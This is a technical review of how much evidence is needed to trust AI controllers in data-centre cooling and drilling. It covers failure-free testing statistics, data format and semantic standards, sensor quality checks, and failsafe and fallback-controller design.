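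Even then the model failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affects energy use. To fix this, the team discarded the old controller's logs, which were about ten times larger, and trained only on data that BCOOLER had produced itself. The tests are a good model for a data sufficiency argument because they check whether the data support predictions of what an action will do, which is what matters for control. But they only work for relationships that engineers already know, so they are likely to miss a plant's dangerous surprises.

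Each experiment lasted three months, with BCOOLER and Trane's controller running on alternate days. The analysts dropped the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and load. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports savings of 9% at a university campus and 13% at a mixed-use building. BCOOLER kept the measured conditions within their limits about as often as Trane's controller did.

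Alternating days over three months gives each controller about 45 days per site, which is decent evidence about average savings but little about extremes. The experiments ran between seasons, and savings shrank in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was close to capacity and the controller had fewer choices.

Data can also stop being sufficient. Luo and colleagues found that chillers lose efficiency over months as scale and dirt build up, then recover at once when cleaned, and that temperature sensors drift until recalibrated. Each cleaning or recalibration made part of the older data misleading. An operator who relies on a data sufficiency argument therefore needs to record which changes to the plant would require reassessing it.

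### Counting failure-free hours

Dangerous events are scarce in well-run plants, so there are few on which to test a detector. Suppose a kick detector catches all 30 kicks in its test data. A detector that misses 10% of kicks would still have about a 4% chance of a perfect score, so the test barely rules out a 10% miss rate.

The general result is the rule of three. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

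p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of kicks, its developers would need it to catch about 300 kicks in a row. Thirty rigs that each have a kick every hundred days would take almost three years to produce that many.

For a controller that runs continuously, hours replace trials. The table gives the failure-free operation that each claim requires.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours | One plant | 100 plants |
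|---|---|---|---|
| Under one failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| Under one in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| Under one in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| Under one in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

If a single plant runs for a year without a dangerous failure, we can conclude only that its rate of such failures is probably below three a year.

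These figures are also optimistic because they depend on assuming that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, that test conditions match those in use, that someone notices every failure and that the system stays the same. A heatwave can strain every data centre in a region at once, so a hundred plants may provide far fewer than a hundred independent trials. BCOOLER retrains every day, so its record from previous days is, strictly speaking, that of a different controller.

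*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the case where an assessor cannot assume that tests are independent. A long run of successes may mean that failures are rare, or that the tests are so similar that they succeed together. The assessor cannot tell which from more successes alone, and so needs other evidence. Surprisingly, a few early failures can help, because they show that the tests were not all copies of one another.

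Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument about software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait on average 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

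Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. An observer who starts with no useful knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance of running another 10,000 is about 9%. That is weak assurance from what most plant managers would consider a good trial.

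Fixing faults as testing finds them brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, and the rest take longer and longer to appear.

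### Evidence beyond the test record

Engineers rarely start from ignorance, since they know how they built the system and how similar ones have behaved. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but show that such knowledge adds little to the evidence from testing. An observer who believes in a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must have more or less believed it already. A good track record also justifies only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next attempt an 11 in 12 chance of success.

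Evidence that software contains no faults is more powerful, because faultless software never fails however long it runs. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes basing predictions on the probability that software is fault-free, combined with a record of failure-free operation. This approach could suit a small interlock that shuts a valve above a set pressure, but it poorly suits a neural network that everybody expects to make errors. At most, one could hope to prove something narrower about the network, such as that its output never leaves a permitted range.

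Prior confidence can also be misplaced. In the slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) notes that expensive analyses concluding that accidents are unlikely enough "are so often wrong".

Simulation looks more promising for cooling than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, meeting the same requirement takes over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 36 million decisions in 3 million hours, which one computer could simulate in six weeks at a tenth of a second each. BCOOLER had up to a minute for each decision. If every simulated decision took the full minute, the same test would take one computer 68 years,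 although many computers could share the work.

It is harder to establish whether the simulated plant behaves like the real one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their argument and agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. However, they argue that this leaves doubt about the test equipment and the "oracle", the program that decides whether each result was correct. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

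For plants, the most practical solution is to require less reliability from the AI. Suppose 3,000 failure-free hours show that the controller fails dangerously less than once in 1,000 hours. Suppose also that a separate protection system has worked on all 3,000 test demands, so it probably fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If the two fail independently, their combined rate is below one failure in a million hours. Four months of operation and a set of trip tests then replace the 342 years of failure-free operation needed to show that rate for the AI alone, though with somewhat lower confidence because either bound could be wrong.

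The protection system has to be independent of the AI. If both read the same temperature sensor and it sticks at 22 °C, both can fail together. The protection system also has to be simple enough to test thoroughly, and the test demands have to resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini recommended separate safety mechanisms in 1993 for much the same reason. They cited British nuclear guidance that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

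Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, adds that engineers repair faults once they have caused a failure. In an aviation example, testing bounds the failure rate at one per 10,000 hours, and one failure in a thousand causes an accident. Each failure gives a 10% chance of finding and repairing a single dangerous fault. If the fleet is grounded during repairs, it can expect ten failures and 0.01 accidents over its life. If it keeps flying during repairs that take three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. The average accident rate is about 1.3 per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion without repairs.

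Bishop concedes that early users may carry more of the risk and that regulators did not accept this kind of argument. The argument also applies poorly to learned controllers, because it assumes that a repair introduces no new fault, whereas retraining a neural network to correct one response can change many others. Repairs also help most across large fleets, so they help little when a model is tailored to a single plant.

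### Old logs, simulated plants and borrowed data

Newer methods try to reduce how much new data each plant must supply. Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller entirely on existing records. As Luo and colleagues explain, these methods usually penalize actions that the records hardly cover, which keeps the controller close to past practice. This precaution is sensible, but it also keeps the controller from finding savings that depend on untried actions.

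The strongest result comes from *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes tests of physics-informed offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre. The paper reports cooling energy savings of 14–21% over 2,000 hours of experiments, with no violations of safety or operating limits. This seems to conflict with the trouble that the Google and Trane projects had with ordinary logs. The built-in physics may supply some of the information missing from the logs, or these particular logs may have been more varied.

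Even if every hour counts as an independent trial, 2,000 hours without a violation show only, by the rule of three, that the rate is below about one in 670 hours, or 13 a year, with 95% confidence. The experiment is good evidence that offline learning can save energy, but it would take much more evidence to show that violations are rare enough for unattended operation.

Synthetic data help most where the equations are reliable and real experiments are costly or dangerous. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a power-grid model that was trained on between 1,346 and 4,042 computed solutions, which took between 15 minutes and 2.6 hours to generate. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) proposes using thermodynamic models to screen out unsafe actions while a controller explores, then using the new data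 to fit models of the fans, pumps and cooling towers.

Synthetic data are much less useful for discovering what the engineers left out, as with ABB's milk batches. The same limit applies to the simulated events that fill gaps in the public 3W dataset of oil-well faults. Bishop notes that accelerated tests, too, will omit any real-world feature missing from the specification. Engineers can use simulated kicks to train a detector and find some of its faults, but not to establish how often it will miss a real kick.

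Data from other plants adds variety, but much of it may be the wrong kind. *Very Exciting* (2026) found that a model trained on standard operating records from several buildings did not control a new building satisfactorily. Models trained on data gathered by deliberately varying the controls performed strongly in 32 simulated buildings without any data from those buildings. These results extend the lesson of the Google experiment from one building to many, and suggest that pooling the logs of a hundred steadily run plants would still leave out much of the data a model needs.

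Researchers often miss this problem because they usually judge transferred models on prediction accuracy, without testing them in control. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds a similar gap in data-centre research, where few studies link prediction accuracy to actual energy savings.

Varied weather in training may also help. In simulations of five cities, *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) found that controllers trained where temperatures vary more, as in New York and Beijing, may transfer better. *ADAPT* (2026) reports better transfer than earlier methods between summer and winter and between Stockholm and Arizona. It also notes that earlier methods still needed data from the new building and offered limited guarantees once the weather or heat load moved outside the training range. These tests measure comfort and energy use,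 so a controller could pass them without ever encountering an equipment fault such as a stuck valve.

Each new building now needs its own detailed simulator. *Building2Building* (2026) aims to replace this with training across a large range of simulated buildings. This can work if the range includes buildings like the new one, and somebody has to support that claim with data from the site.

*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), a competition to build one controller for many buildings, plans to test the winning entries on real buildings after a contest in simulation. Its organisers attribute the poor record of transfer partly to the scarcity of data from more than one building, and partly to controllers that depend on one site's equipment, weather or data ontology (the scheme that names its signals and defines how they relate). A second plant's records may cover the conditions missing from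 the first plant's, but they are no help until someone has matched the two plants' signals.

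## Standard formats and meanings for input data

Before a model can use a plant's data, someone has to match the plant's signals to the model's inputs. Standard formats would spare suppliers from repeating that work at every site. Mismatches are also a safety risk, because a value with the wrong unit or label is usually still plausible. Suppose a cooling controller has to keep a full cold aisle below 27 °C, but a technician has connected it to the sensor in a half-empty aisle next door. That sensor reads 22 °C, so the controller turns down the cooling to save energy. The full aisle then overheats, even though every component is working as designed and every log entry looks normal.

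It helps to separate four layers, because a signal can be right in one layer and wrong in the next.

| Layer | What it has to settle | An error that can get past the checks before it |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and file format | How a value travels from the sensor to the model and how software reads it | The network delivers "23,5" intact, but the receiving program ignores the comma and stores 235 |
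| Units and time stamps | What the number counts, and when | The program correctly reads a temperature rise of 12, but the rise is in °F and the model expects °C |
| Meaning | Which sensor, where, measuring what | The unit and time are right, but the reading comes from return air instead of supply air |
| Quality | Whether to trust this reading now | The right sensor froze at 22 °C last week and still reports every minute |

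A rise of 12 °F is only 6.7 °C. The heat that air removes is proportional to its temperature rise, so if the model read the 12 as °C, it would overestimate heat removal by 80%. A range check on the rise would not catch the error, because 12 is an ordinary value in either unit.

A number can be ambiguous even when its unit is right. D-WIS, an industry group that develops standards for exchanging drilling data, gives examples in its *Semantic Network*. Pressure may be measured from a vacuum or from atmospheric pressure, and compass direction from magnetic north, true north or the north of a map grid. One reading can also have several time stamps, from the sensor, the recording system and each later receiver. The choice of time stamp matters most for tools deep in the well that send their data slowly, as pressure pulses in the mud. If the bit advances 30 metres an hour and the receiver stamps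 a reading two minutes late, the log places the reading a metre too deep.

Clock errors can also hide cause and effect. If the log of valve positions runs five minutes late, the air will seem to cool before the valve opens, and a model trained on that log may learn that the valve has no effect on temperature.

### Why the sampling rate belongs in the format

Flutura's request for vibration readings at least every millisecond amounts to 1,000 readings a second. At that rate, readings can represent vibration only below 500 Hz, half the sampling rate, because they need more than two points in each cycle. Faster vibration does not disappear from the data. It shows up as a slower vibration that isn't there, which engineers call aliasing. For a vibration at 900 Hz, the nth reading is

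sin(2π × 900 × n/1000) = sin(2πn − 2π × 100 × n/1000) = −sin(2π × 100 × n/1000)

An inverted 100 Hz vibration would give exactly these readings. In general, the false frequency is the difference between the true frequency and the nearest whole multiple of the sampling rate.

Data logged too slowly has the same problem. A drill pipe that turns at 121 revolutions a minute and wobbles once per turn vibrates at about 2.017 Hz. Readings taken once a second would show one smooth cycle a minute, which a model could mistake for a slow swing in load or pressure.

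A filter can prevent this by removing the fast vibration before sampling. Afterwards, software cannot distinguish a real 100 Hz vibration from a false one without other information. Real filters cut off gradually, so 1,000 readings a second are useful only up to perhaps 400 Hz.

Filtering can also remove information a model needs. One application in D-WIS's *Use cases* requires unprocessed acceleration readings at more than 120 Hz. D-WIS's examples of signal processing include a moving average over 2.56 seconds. A supplier could apply that average and still publish a value every millisecond, which would nominally satisfy Flutura's request, but the average would reduce a 10 Hz vibration to about 1% of its amplitude. A description of the signal therefore has to include both the filter and the rate.

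### What the main standards settle

WITSML (Wellsite Information Transfer Standard Markup Language) is the drilling industry's format for sending well data between companies. Its logs store each series under a short name, or mnemonic. According to D-WIS's *Semantic of Drilling Real-time Signals*, software needs that mnemonic beforehand to find the right series, while with the older format WITS0 it needs the value's position in the record. D-WIS's *DDHub semantic model* therefore classes WITSML logs as "syntactical", meaning that programs can exchange the numbers but a person has to interpret them. The rest of WITSML's data model has agreed meanings, though they are fixed in advance.

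OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture) is a general standard for communication between industrial devices. It covers transport, and industries can add agreed meanings through "companion specifications". Two rigs can therefore both use OPC UA even if one exchanges only bare tags and the other shares a full model of its equipment. *A formal mapping between OPC UA and the Semantic Web* (Schiekofer, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports that OPC UA also had no formal semantics, so software could not automatically validate the models people built with it. The paper translates those models into the formal languages of the Semantic Web so that programs can search them and reason about them.

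Two standards for buildings build on those languages. Brick is an open vocabulary for equipment, rooms, data points and the relations between them, and its latest version has 936 classes of point. ASHRAE's proposed Standard 223P describes in more detail how equipment connects and what flows through it. The current draft, *Semantic Data Model for Analytics and Automation Applications in Buildings* (2026), uses the example of a sensor named T16, which doesn't indicate what the sensor measures. The model records that T16 measures the temperature of the air leaving air handling unit 1, and that the unit gets its chilled water from chiller 3. The readings stay in the building's control system, and the model holds the address where software can find them.

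Software can also check a 223P model against the standard's rules. It will report a violation if, for example, someone attaches a property of water to a duct that carries air. However, it cannot detect that a valid model differs from the real plant, as when someone has swapped the labels of two air sensors.

### One signal through D-WIS

Another problem in drilling is that the plant keeps changing. JPT's *Semantic Framework Aligns Real-Time Drilling-Management and Control Applications*, a 2020 summary of the research behind D-WIS, notes that the set of available signals changes almost daily as companies come and go and crews run new tools into the hole. Each change forces someone to reconfigure every application by hand, which can introduce errors.

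Take the flow of mud out of the well, one of the main signs of a kick. Suppose a service company's meter publishes this flow under the tag FO2_AVG. The company keeps its tag. D-WIS's *Background* explains that every participant on a rig has its own names, so the group asks each one to add a description once instead of renaming everything. The description consists of short facts, each with a subject, a verb and an object. In plain words, they might be:

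- FO2_AVG is a measurement.
- FO2_AVG has the quantity volumetric flow rate.
- FO2_AVG has the unit litres per minute.
- FO2_AVG comes from a measured mass flow and a measured density.
- FO2_AVG belongs to the return line from the well.

Semantic rules then test whether the facts are consistent with each other. The return line, for instance, appears on a logical map of the rig's hydraulic circuit. If a new description gives a component on that map the wrong number of inlets or outlets, the software undoes the change.

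A kick detector from another company can now search for the data it needs without knowing the tag. It sends a query in SPARQL, a language for searching such networks of facts, for a volumetric flow rate in the return line that is calculated from measured mass flow and density. The query specifies these measurements because many rigs only estimate the flow from a paddle that the mud pushes aside. If the search finds only a paddle, the detector can widen its alarm limits or warn the crew that it cannot detect kicks from the available data.

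A real query in D-WIS's *DWIS.MicroState.Model* works this way. It finds a computed description of the current drilling state using eight conditions, which include the type of data, the kind of model that generates it and the program that provides it. None of the conditions is a vendor's tag. The application then reads the live OPC UA variable that the result points to. If the crew replaces the flow meter, the new meter comes with its own description and the detector repeats its search.

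Data descriptions also have to state any corrections already applied. For example, hookload is the weight hanging from the rig's hook. Some systems measure it at the top of the drill pipe and then add a standard weight for the travelling block above, so that the figure resembles the traditional measurement. If the description omits this correction, an application may add the block's weight a second time.

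An application also needs to know what the crew is doing. In one D-WIS use case, a volume-based kick detector raises a false alarm whenever the crew pumps mud into the active tank. In another, the hookload reading jumps by 15 tons when the crew recalibrates the sensor. A permanent description of the sensors would not explain either event, so someone has to publish the change when it happens.

### Checking readings while the plant runs

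Sensors can fail even when their data is correctly described, so software also has to test each reading before the model uses it. A range check rejects values that the process could not produce, such as a cold aisle at −40 °C, and a rate-of-change check rejects jumps that are too fast to be real. The limits for both should come from physics and not from a few months of normal operation, because checks fitted to normal data could reject the unusual readings produced by an emergency such as a well kick or a chiller failure.

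An old time stamp is easy to detect, but a frozen sensor that sends the same value with new time stamps is harder to notice. The usual check is for too many repeated values. Suppose a healthy sensor repeats its previous reading half the time. If the repeats are independent, the chance of 20 in a row is about one in a million. With one reading a minute, an alarm set at 20 repeats would go off falsely about once in four years for one sensor, but about every day and a half in a hall with a thousand such sensors. A sensor that really froze would mislead the model for 20 minutes before the alarm went off.

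Slow drift passes all of these tests, so the remaining option is to compare sensors. If three sensors measure the same air, their median is never worse than the second-best reading, however wrong the third is. With only two, software can detect a disagreement but not determine which sensor is right. A known physical relationship can sometimes replace the extra sensor. For instance, the heat that the cooling air removes should roughly equal the electrical power of the servers. On a rig, comparing sensors is a crude test. If traditional sensors have errors of ±20%, as de Wardt reported, two sensors working normally can give readings of the same pit volume that differ by 40% of the true volume.

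When a check fails, the software should not substitute a zero, since zero may be a valid reading. It can give the model an explicit marker for missing data, provided the developers included such gaps in training. It can also supply the last good value, or an estimate from neighbouring sensors, along with a flag and the age of the data. A last good value has a limited life:

longest safe hold = safety margin ÷ fastest credible change

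If the margin is 2 °C and the air could warm by 0.5 °C a minute, the hold can last at most four minutes, minus the time the plant needs to respond. After that, something other than the model has to take over, as in the safe modes that D-WIS's *Drilling Process Protection* defines for rigs.

Logged commands need checking too. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a test of learning controllers on home heating and cooling, describes how a network fault can stop a command from reaching the equipment while the log records it as carried out. A controller that learns from the log will then learn the wrong effect for that command. The remedy was to read the setpoint back from the thermostat and use the data for training only after confirming that it had changed.

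### How much harm bad inputs do

Faulty sensor readings do not always make a controller perform worse. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 building zones for 30 days. It compared a controller that increased ventilation whenever measured carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million with an ideal controller that could read the true level. Noise, drift and missing readings changed 2.6% of the decisions but had almost no effect on air quality, energy use or comfort. With eight times the drift, 7% of the decisions changed, and the results were still close to those of the ideal controller.

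The precautions made matters slightly worse. Taking the median of the last three readings raised the disagreement from 2.6% to 6.3% without improving the outcome, probably because readings came only every 15 minutes and the median delayed the response to real changes.

The simulated building's tolerance of ordinary drift does not show that plants tolerate bad data in general. The drift grows to only about 33 ppm in a month and is as likely to be upwards as downwards, so its effects partly cancel. A swapped label or a wrong unit produces an error that stays in one direction until someone finds it. The consequences also differ, since a few extra minutes of stale air do little damage, whereas a few minutes' delay in noticing a kick can matter a great deal.

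Data from real buildings can be much worse than their descriptions suggest. *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (Jung, 2026) tested 2,683 recorded series from eight buildings with Brick descriptions and found 25% of the series unusable. All 104 occupancy sensors never changed value during the year. All 181 heating commands failed because the archive sampled them only about once every eight hours. Of the 803 zone temperature sensors, 213 also failed. A check of the descriptions alone would have counted these series as available.

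With data missing, Jung's AI agent could answer fewer questions, but its accuracy changed little. It was right on 95% of the questions that the real data supported, about the same as in simulation. This is reassuring for an agent that can decline to answer, but a controller has to choose a setpoint every few minutes. Even the agent did not always decline when setpoint readings were missing. In simulated tests, it gave eight answers based on design values stored in the building's description, and four were wrong because the setpoint in use had changed.

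Inconsistent labels also distort the records that maintenance models learn from. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) cites a comparison in which two organisations classified the same turbine reports. The ratio between their failure rates ranged from 0.71 to 3.5, depending on the subsystem. A failure-prediction model would be affected by that disagreement as well as by its own errors, which supports Flutura's request for common fault codes.

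None of these studies measured how a mislabelled sensor affects a working cooling plant or rig. The case for treating labels as a safety matter still depends more on reasoning about how a wrong label could cause harm than on incident counts.

### Language models that match tags

Much of the work in 2026 uses language models to do the matching. *Brick-DICL* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model examples of similar points that people have already labelled, narrows the 936 Brick classes to 20 candidates, and then asks for the best three. Several models do this separately, and people review the points on which they disagree. The method beat eight alternatives on two buildings, but its accuracy is only plotted, with no error rates stated. An answer also counts as correct if it is the parent of the right class, so a general "air temperature sensor" could pass for a return-air sensor,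 a distinction that a cooling controller needs. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models with similar training may make the same mistake.

*CRASM-Gate* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) gives error counts for a test of 1,440 cases. In each case, a program reads a signal's description in one industrial standard and has to pick its match in another from among 5 to 13 candidates.

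| Method | Wrong matches | Error rate | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 670 | 46.5% | 24.5 seconds |
| Fixed rules that score context, units and equipment | 10 | 0.7% | 0.07 seconds |
| The same rules with help from the language model | 9 | 0.6% | 15.8 seconds |

All three methods gave every answer in a valid format, including the language model's 670 wrong answers. The language model made no errors on easy cases but was right on only 19% of medium ones, where several candidates had the same kind of signal in different contexts.

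The gap probably overstates the advantage of rules. The researchers built the harder cases around the distinction between where a signal comes from and where it should go, which their rules handle explicitly. They also used a small model that runs locally, and the choice of model can greatly affect the results. Jung found that five local models scored between 0% and 98.5% on one set of questions about building data.

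Even at an error rate of 0.7%, the matches need checking. BCOOLER, the cooling controller from the previous section, had 50 inputs. If each had an independent 0.7% chance of a wrong match, the chance of at least one wrong match would be about 29%.

*Plant Memory* (2026) had a similar result with maintenance records. A language model identified the type of failure correctly in 55% of cases, compared with 89% for fixed rules. It often took the word "preventive" in a work order literally and filed real wear failures as planned work. Letting it overrule the rules removed 99 failures from the records and reduced the accuracy of diagnosis from 82% to 75%. The model was more useful for filling fields that the rules had left blank, where 13 of its 17 entries for actions and symptoms were right. The records were synthetic, so the rules may do worse on the messier language of real technicians.

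The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) recommends using language models to clean up point names in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) systems, but having a person confirm where each sensor is and which equipment it belongs to.

### Slow adoption and false descriptions

Standards may spread too slowly to rely on. *ASHRAE BACnet Committee Works with Other Organizations on New Standard* (McGowan, 2018) announced the proposal for 223P in March 2018. ASHRAE opened the first public review of the full standard in June 2025, and the text was still a draft at the second review in April 2026. D-WIS lets each supplier decide how much to describe, depending on its business model and contracts, so a supplier that profits from being hard to replace has little reason to describe much.

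Standards also change. Jung found 1,084 zone setpoints whose Brick classes had been renamed. Software that searched only for the old names would have missed all of them without warning.

The more serious objection is that a standard does not ensure that the data are correct. An incorrect description of a signal may even do more damage in a standard format, because every application that searches for the signal will use it. Technicians also no longer connect each application by hand, which is when they might have noticed the error.

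Although adoption is slow, a plant doesn't have to wait for its whole industry. Its owner can require standard formats and meanings in a contract. The U.S. Department of Energy's *ASHRAE Standard 223P* describes how software could check whether a delivered model is complete enough for a given application. An application can also be designed not to run when a fact it needs is missing, which is safer than assuming a default unit or location.

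A written description may be false, but engineers can test it. They can change one fan speed or valve position at a time, within safe limits, and check that the expected sensor responds. This would expose swapped labels that format checks miss, and it is worth repeating after any work on the sensors or wiring. The test is easier in a server hall than on a drilling rig, where the crew can compare the flow meter with the pumps' output while mud circulates normally but cannot cause a kick to see which signal changes.

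## Failsafe modes and their use in data-centre cooling

When a cooling controller no longer has a reliable temperature reading, it can hold its last setting for only a few minutes. After that, something else has to run the cooling, and the plant's engineers have to choose it in advance. ABB asked for standards on a "failsafe mode of operation" without defining the term, and engineers use several related terms for different arrangements.

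| Term | Meaning | Example in a cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Failsafe mode | Prearranged behaviour that brings the process to a safe state when the AI or its inputs fail | Every fan goes to full speed |
| Fail-operational design | The plant keeps its full function after a part fails | A spare chiller starts, and the servers stay at the same temperature |
| Fallback controller | A simpler, trusted controller, or a person, that takes over from the AI | The old rule-based controller resumes |
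| Degraded operation | The plant keeps running but does less, or does it less well | The hall runs colder and uses more energy |
| Emergency shutdown | The process stops | Servers switch off before heat damages them |

Several of these terms can apply to one event. If the AI crashes and the old controller takes over and supplies colder air, the old controller is a fallback controller, the plant is in degraded operation, and the whole arrangement is the plant's failsafe mode. The design isn't fail-operational because the energy savings stop, although a customer who rents the servers would notice no difference.

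A safe state is a condition in which harm is acceptably unlikely for a stated length of time. For example, a data hall cooled by a tank of chilled water is safe only until the water warms up.

### Why "off" is not a safe state

Many machines are safe without power. In a gas boiler, for example, a spring closes the fuel valve when the current fails. A server hall is not safe without power, because running servers keep producing heat and removing it takes power. Even if a spring opens the chilled-water valve, the fans still need power.

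A short power disturbance can also stop the cooling while the servers keep running, because batteries usually support the servers but large motors often trip. In August 2023, according to Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident*, a voltage sag tripped some of the cooling units at a Microsoft data centre in eastern Australia. Customers had problems with Microsoft's cloud services until 1 September.

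Full cooling is usually the safer default, but it can fail too. In the network operators' discussion *"Hypothetical" Datacenter Overheating*, one operator points out that cooling systems often don't run well in extreme cold. That operator's buildings have large outside-air intakes with dampers that staff can work by hand if the controls fail. Outside air is a good backup in a cold snap but not in a heatwave, so the right failsafe setting may depend on the weather.

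Shutting down the servers removes the source of heat but also interrupts their work. UPPMAX's *Total loss of datacenter cooling* (2023) describes an emergency shutdown at Uppsala University's computing centre, which staff began when the cooling had failed and had not come back. Cooling returned 40 minutes after the first alarm, but the computing clusters took another two to three hours to return to production. In hindsight, a shorter shutdown might have been enough, but nobody knew during the outage how long it would last.

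### How quickly a server hall heats up

The shortest possible warning time comes from assuming that the air absorbs all the heat. Take a hall with 2,000 cubic metres of air and servers that draw one megawatt:

time = (density × volume × specific heat × temperature rise) ÷ power

= (1.2 kg/m³ × 2,000 m³ × 1,005 J/kg·K × 10 K) ÷ 1,000,000 W ≈ 24 seconds

So the air would warm by 10 °C in 24 seconds. This time depends heavily on how densely the servers are packed. Dickens's *The Heat Is On But The CRACs Are Off... Now What?* illustrates an outage in a room with 50 watts of equipment per square foot. With a three-metre ceiling, the same calculation gives about 67 seconds for that room.

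In real halls, a lot of metal, and often a lot of cold water, also absorbs heat. The next table adds 50 tonnes of racks and servers (100 racks of 500 kilograms, each drawing 10 kilowatts) and then 20 cubic metres of chilled water.

| What absorbs the heat | Heat capacity | Time to warm by 10 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Air alone | 2.4 MJ per °C | 24 seconds |
| Air, racks and servers | 27 MJ per °C | 4.6 minutes |
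| The same, plus chilled water | 111 MJ per °C | 18.5 minutes |

Both of the longer times are optimistic because they are based on everything warming together. Air warms before metal, so the servers' intake air gets hot sooner than the table indicates. The water slows the warming only if pumps and fans keep running to carry heat to it.

Measured heating times are scarce and not very precise. In June 2021, the chilled-water supply to a computing room at Brookhaven National Laboratory failed, and monitoring software shut down the servers at about 1 pm. The outage notice from the laboratory's computing centre, SDCC (2021), puts the start of the failure at around 12:30 pm. *SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21* (Latif, 2021), a set of slides from two days later, puts it at around 11 am. The room therefore took between about half an hour and two hours to reach the shutdown temperature, far longer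 than the bound for air alone.

A supervisory controller that acts every five minutes is too slow to be the only protection. If the cooling stops just after it acts, the hall in the second row of the table warms by about 11 °C before the next decision. Even then the controller can only issue a new setpoint, which does nothing if the fans have stopped.

A bad setting gives somewhat more time than a total failure. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a heat balance for a well-mixed hall, which amounts to this:

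dT/dt = (c × f / C) × (T_in − T) + Q / C

T is the hall temperature, T_in the temperature of the supply air, f the airflow, c the specific heat of air, Q the heat from the servers and C the heat capacity of the hall. With one megawatt of server heat and 83 kilograms of air a second, the hall settles at 12 °C above the supply air. If a controller halves the airflow, the hall warms towards 24 °C above it. Almost all of that rise happens within five minutes if C covers only the air, but the hall warms by only about 4 °C in that time if C also includes the racks. The controller may then still be able to correct its mistake.

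### Handing control to a simpler controller

Simplex, or run-time assurance, is a standard pattern for using a controller that engineers cannot fully trust. It has four parts. An untrusted controller, here the AI, normally runs the plant. A monitor tracks the plant and the AI's proposed actions. A trusted fallback controller is simple enough to test thoroughly, and a switching rule determines when it takes over. The safety argument depends on the last three parts, so nobody has to prove that the neural network is always right. Safe Mode Management is a similar approach used in automated drilling.

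That argument depends on when the switch happens. Let R be the set of plant conditions from which the fallback controller can still keep every temperature within its limit. The monitor should allow an AI action only if every condition that could follow before the next check is also in R. If the monitor switches only after a temperature has crossed its limit, the plant is already outside R.

For a single temperature, the rule reduces to a threshold:

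switching temperature = limit − fastest warming rate × (checking interval + confirmation time + response time)

Suppose the limit is 32 °C, the figure Wang and colleagues give for a common class of server, and the hall can warm by 2.2 °C a minute, as in the example with racks. The monitor checks every 10 seconds and needs 30 seconds to rule out a sensor glitch, and the fans need 60 seconds to reach full speed. The hall could warm by about 3.7 °C in those 100 seconds, so the switch has to happen at 28.3 °C or below.

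If the only check came every five minutes, with the other delays unchanged, the threshold would drop to 17.7 °C. That is below ASHRAE's recommended range, so the fallback would have to take over before the AI could do anything useful. If air alone absorbed the heat, the hall would warm by 42 °C in 100 seconds, which is too fast even for the ten-second monitor. A hall that dense needs uninterrupted cooling, such as battery-backed fans and pumps.

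The set R can also shrink while every temperature stays the same. Suppose the AI switches off the second of two chillers on a mild night, and restarting it takes ten minutes. The hall is still at 24 °C, but if the fallback took over, it would have only half the cooling for the first ten minutes. A monitor that measures only temperatures would miss this. It also needs to track which machines are running and how quickly the others can start, or else the engineers have to set a minimum number of chillers that the AI must keep running.

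Temperature should not be the only trigger, because by the time it rises the fault is already at work. Useful earlier signs include:

- readings that have stopped arriving or stopped changing
- an AI output outside its permitted range
- a gap between the temperature that the AI predicted and the one that followed, which can reveal a failed fan long before any limit is near
- loss of contact with the AI.

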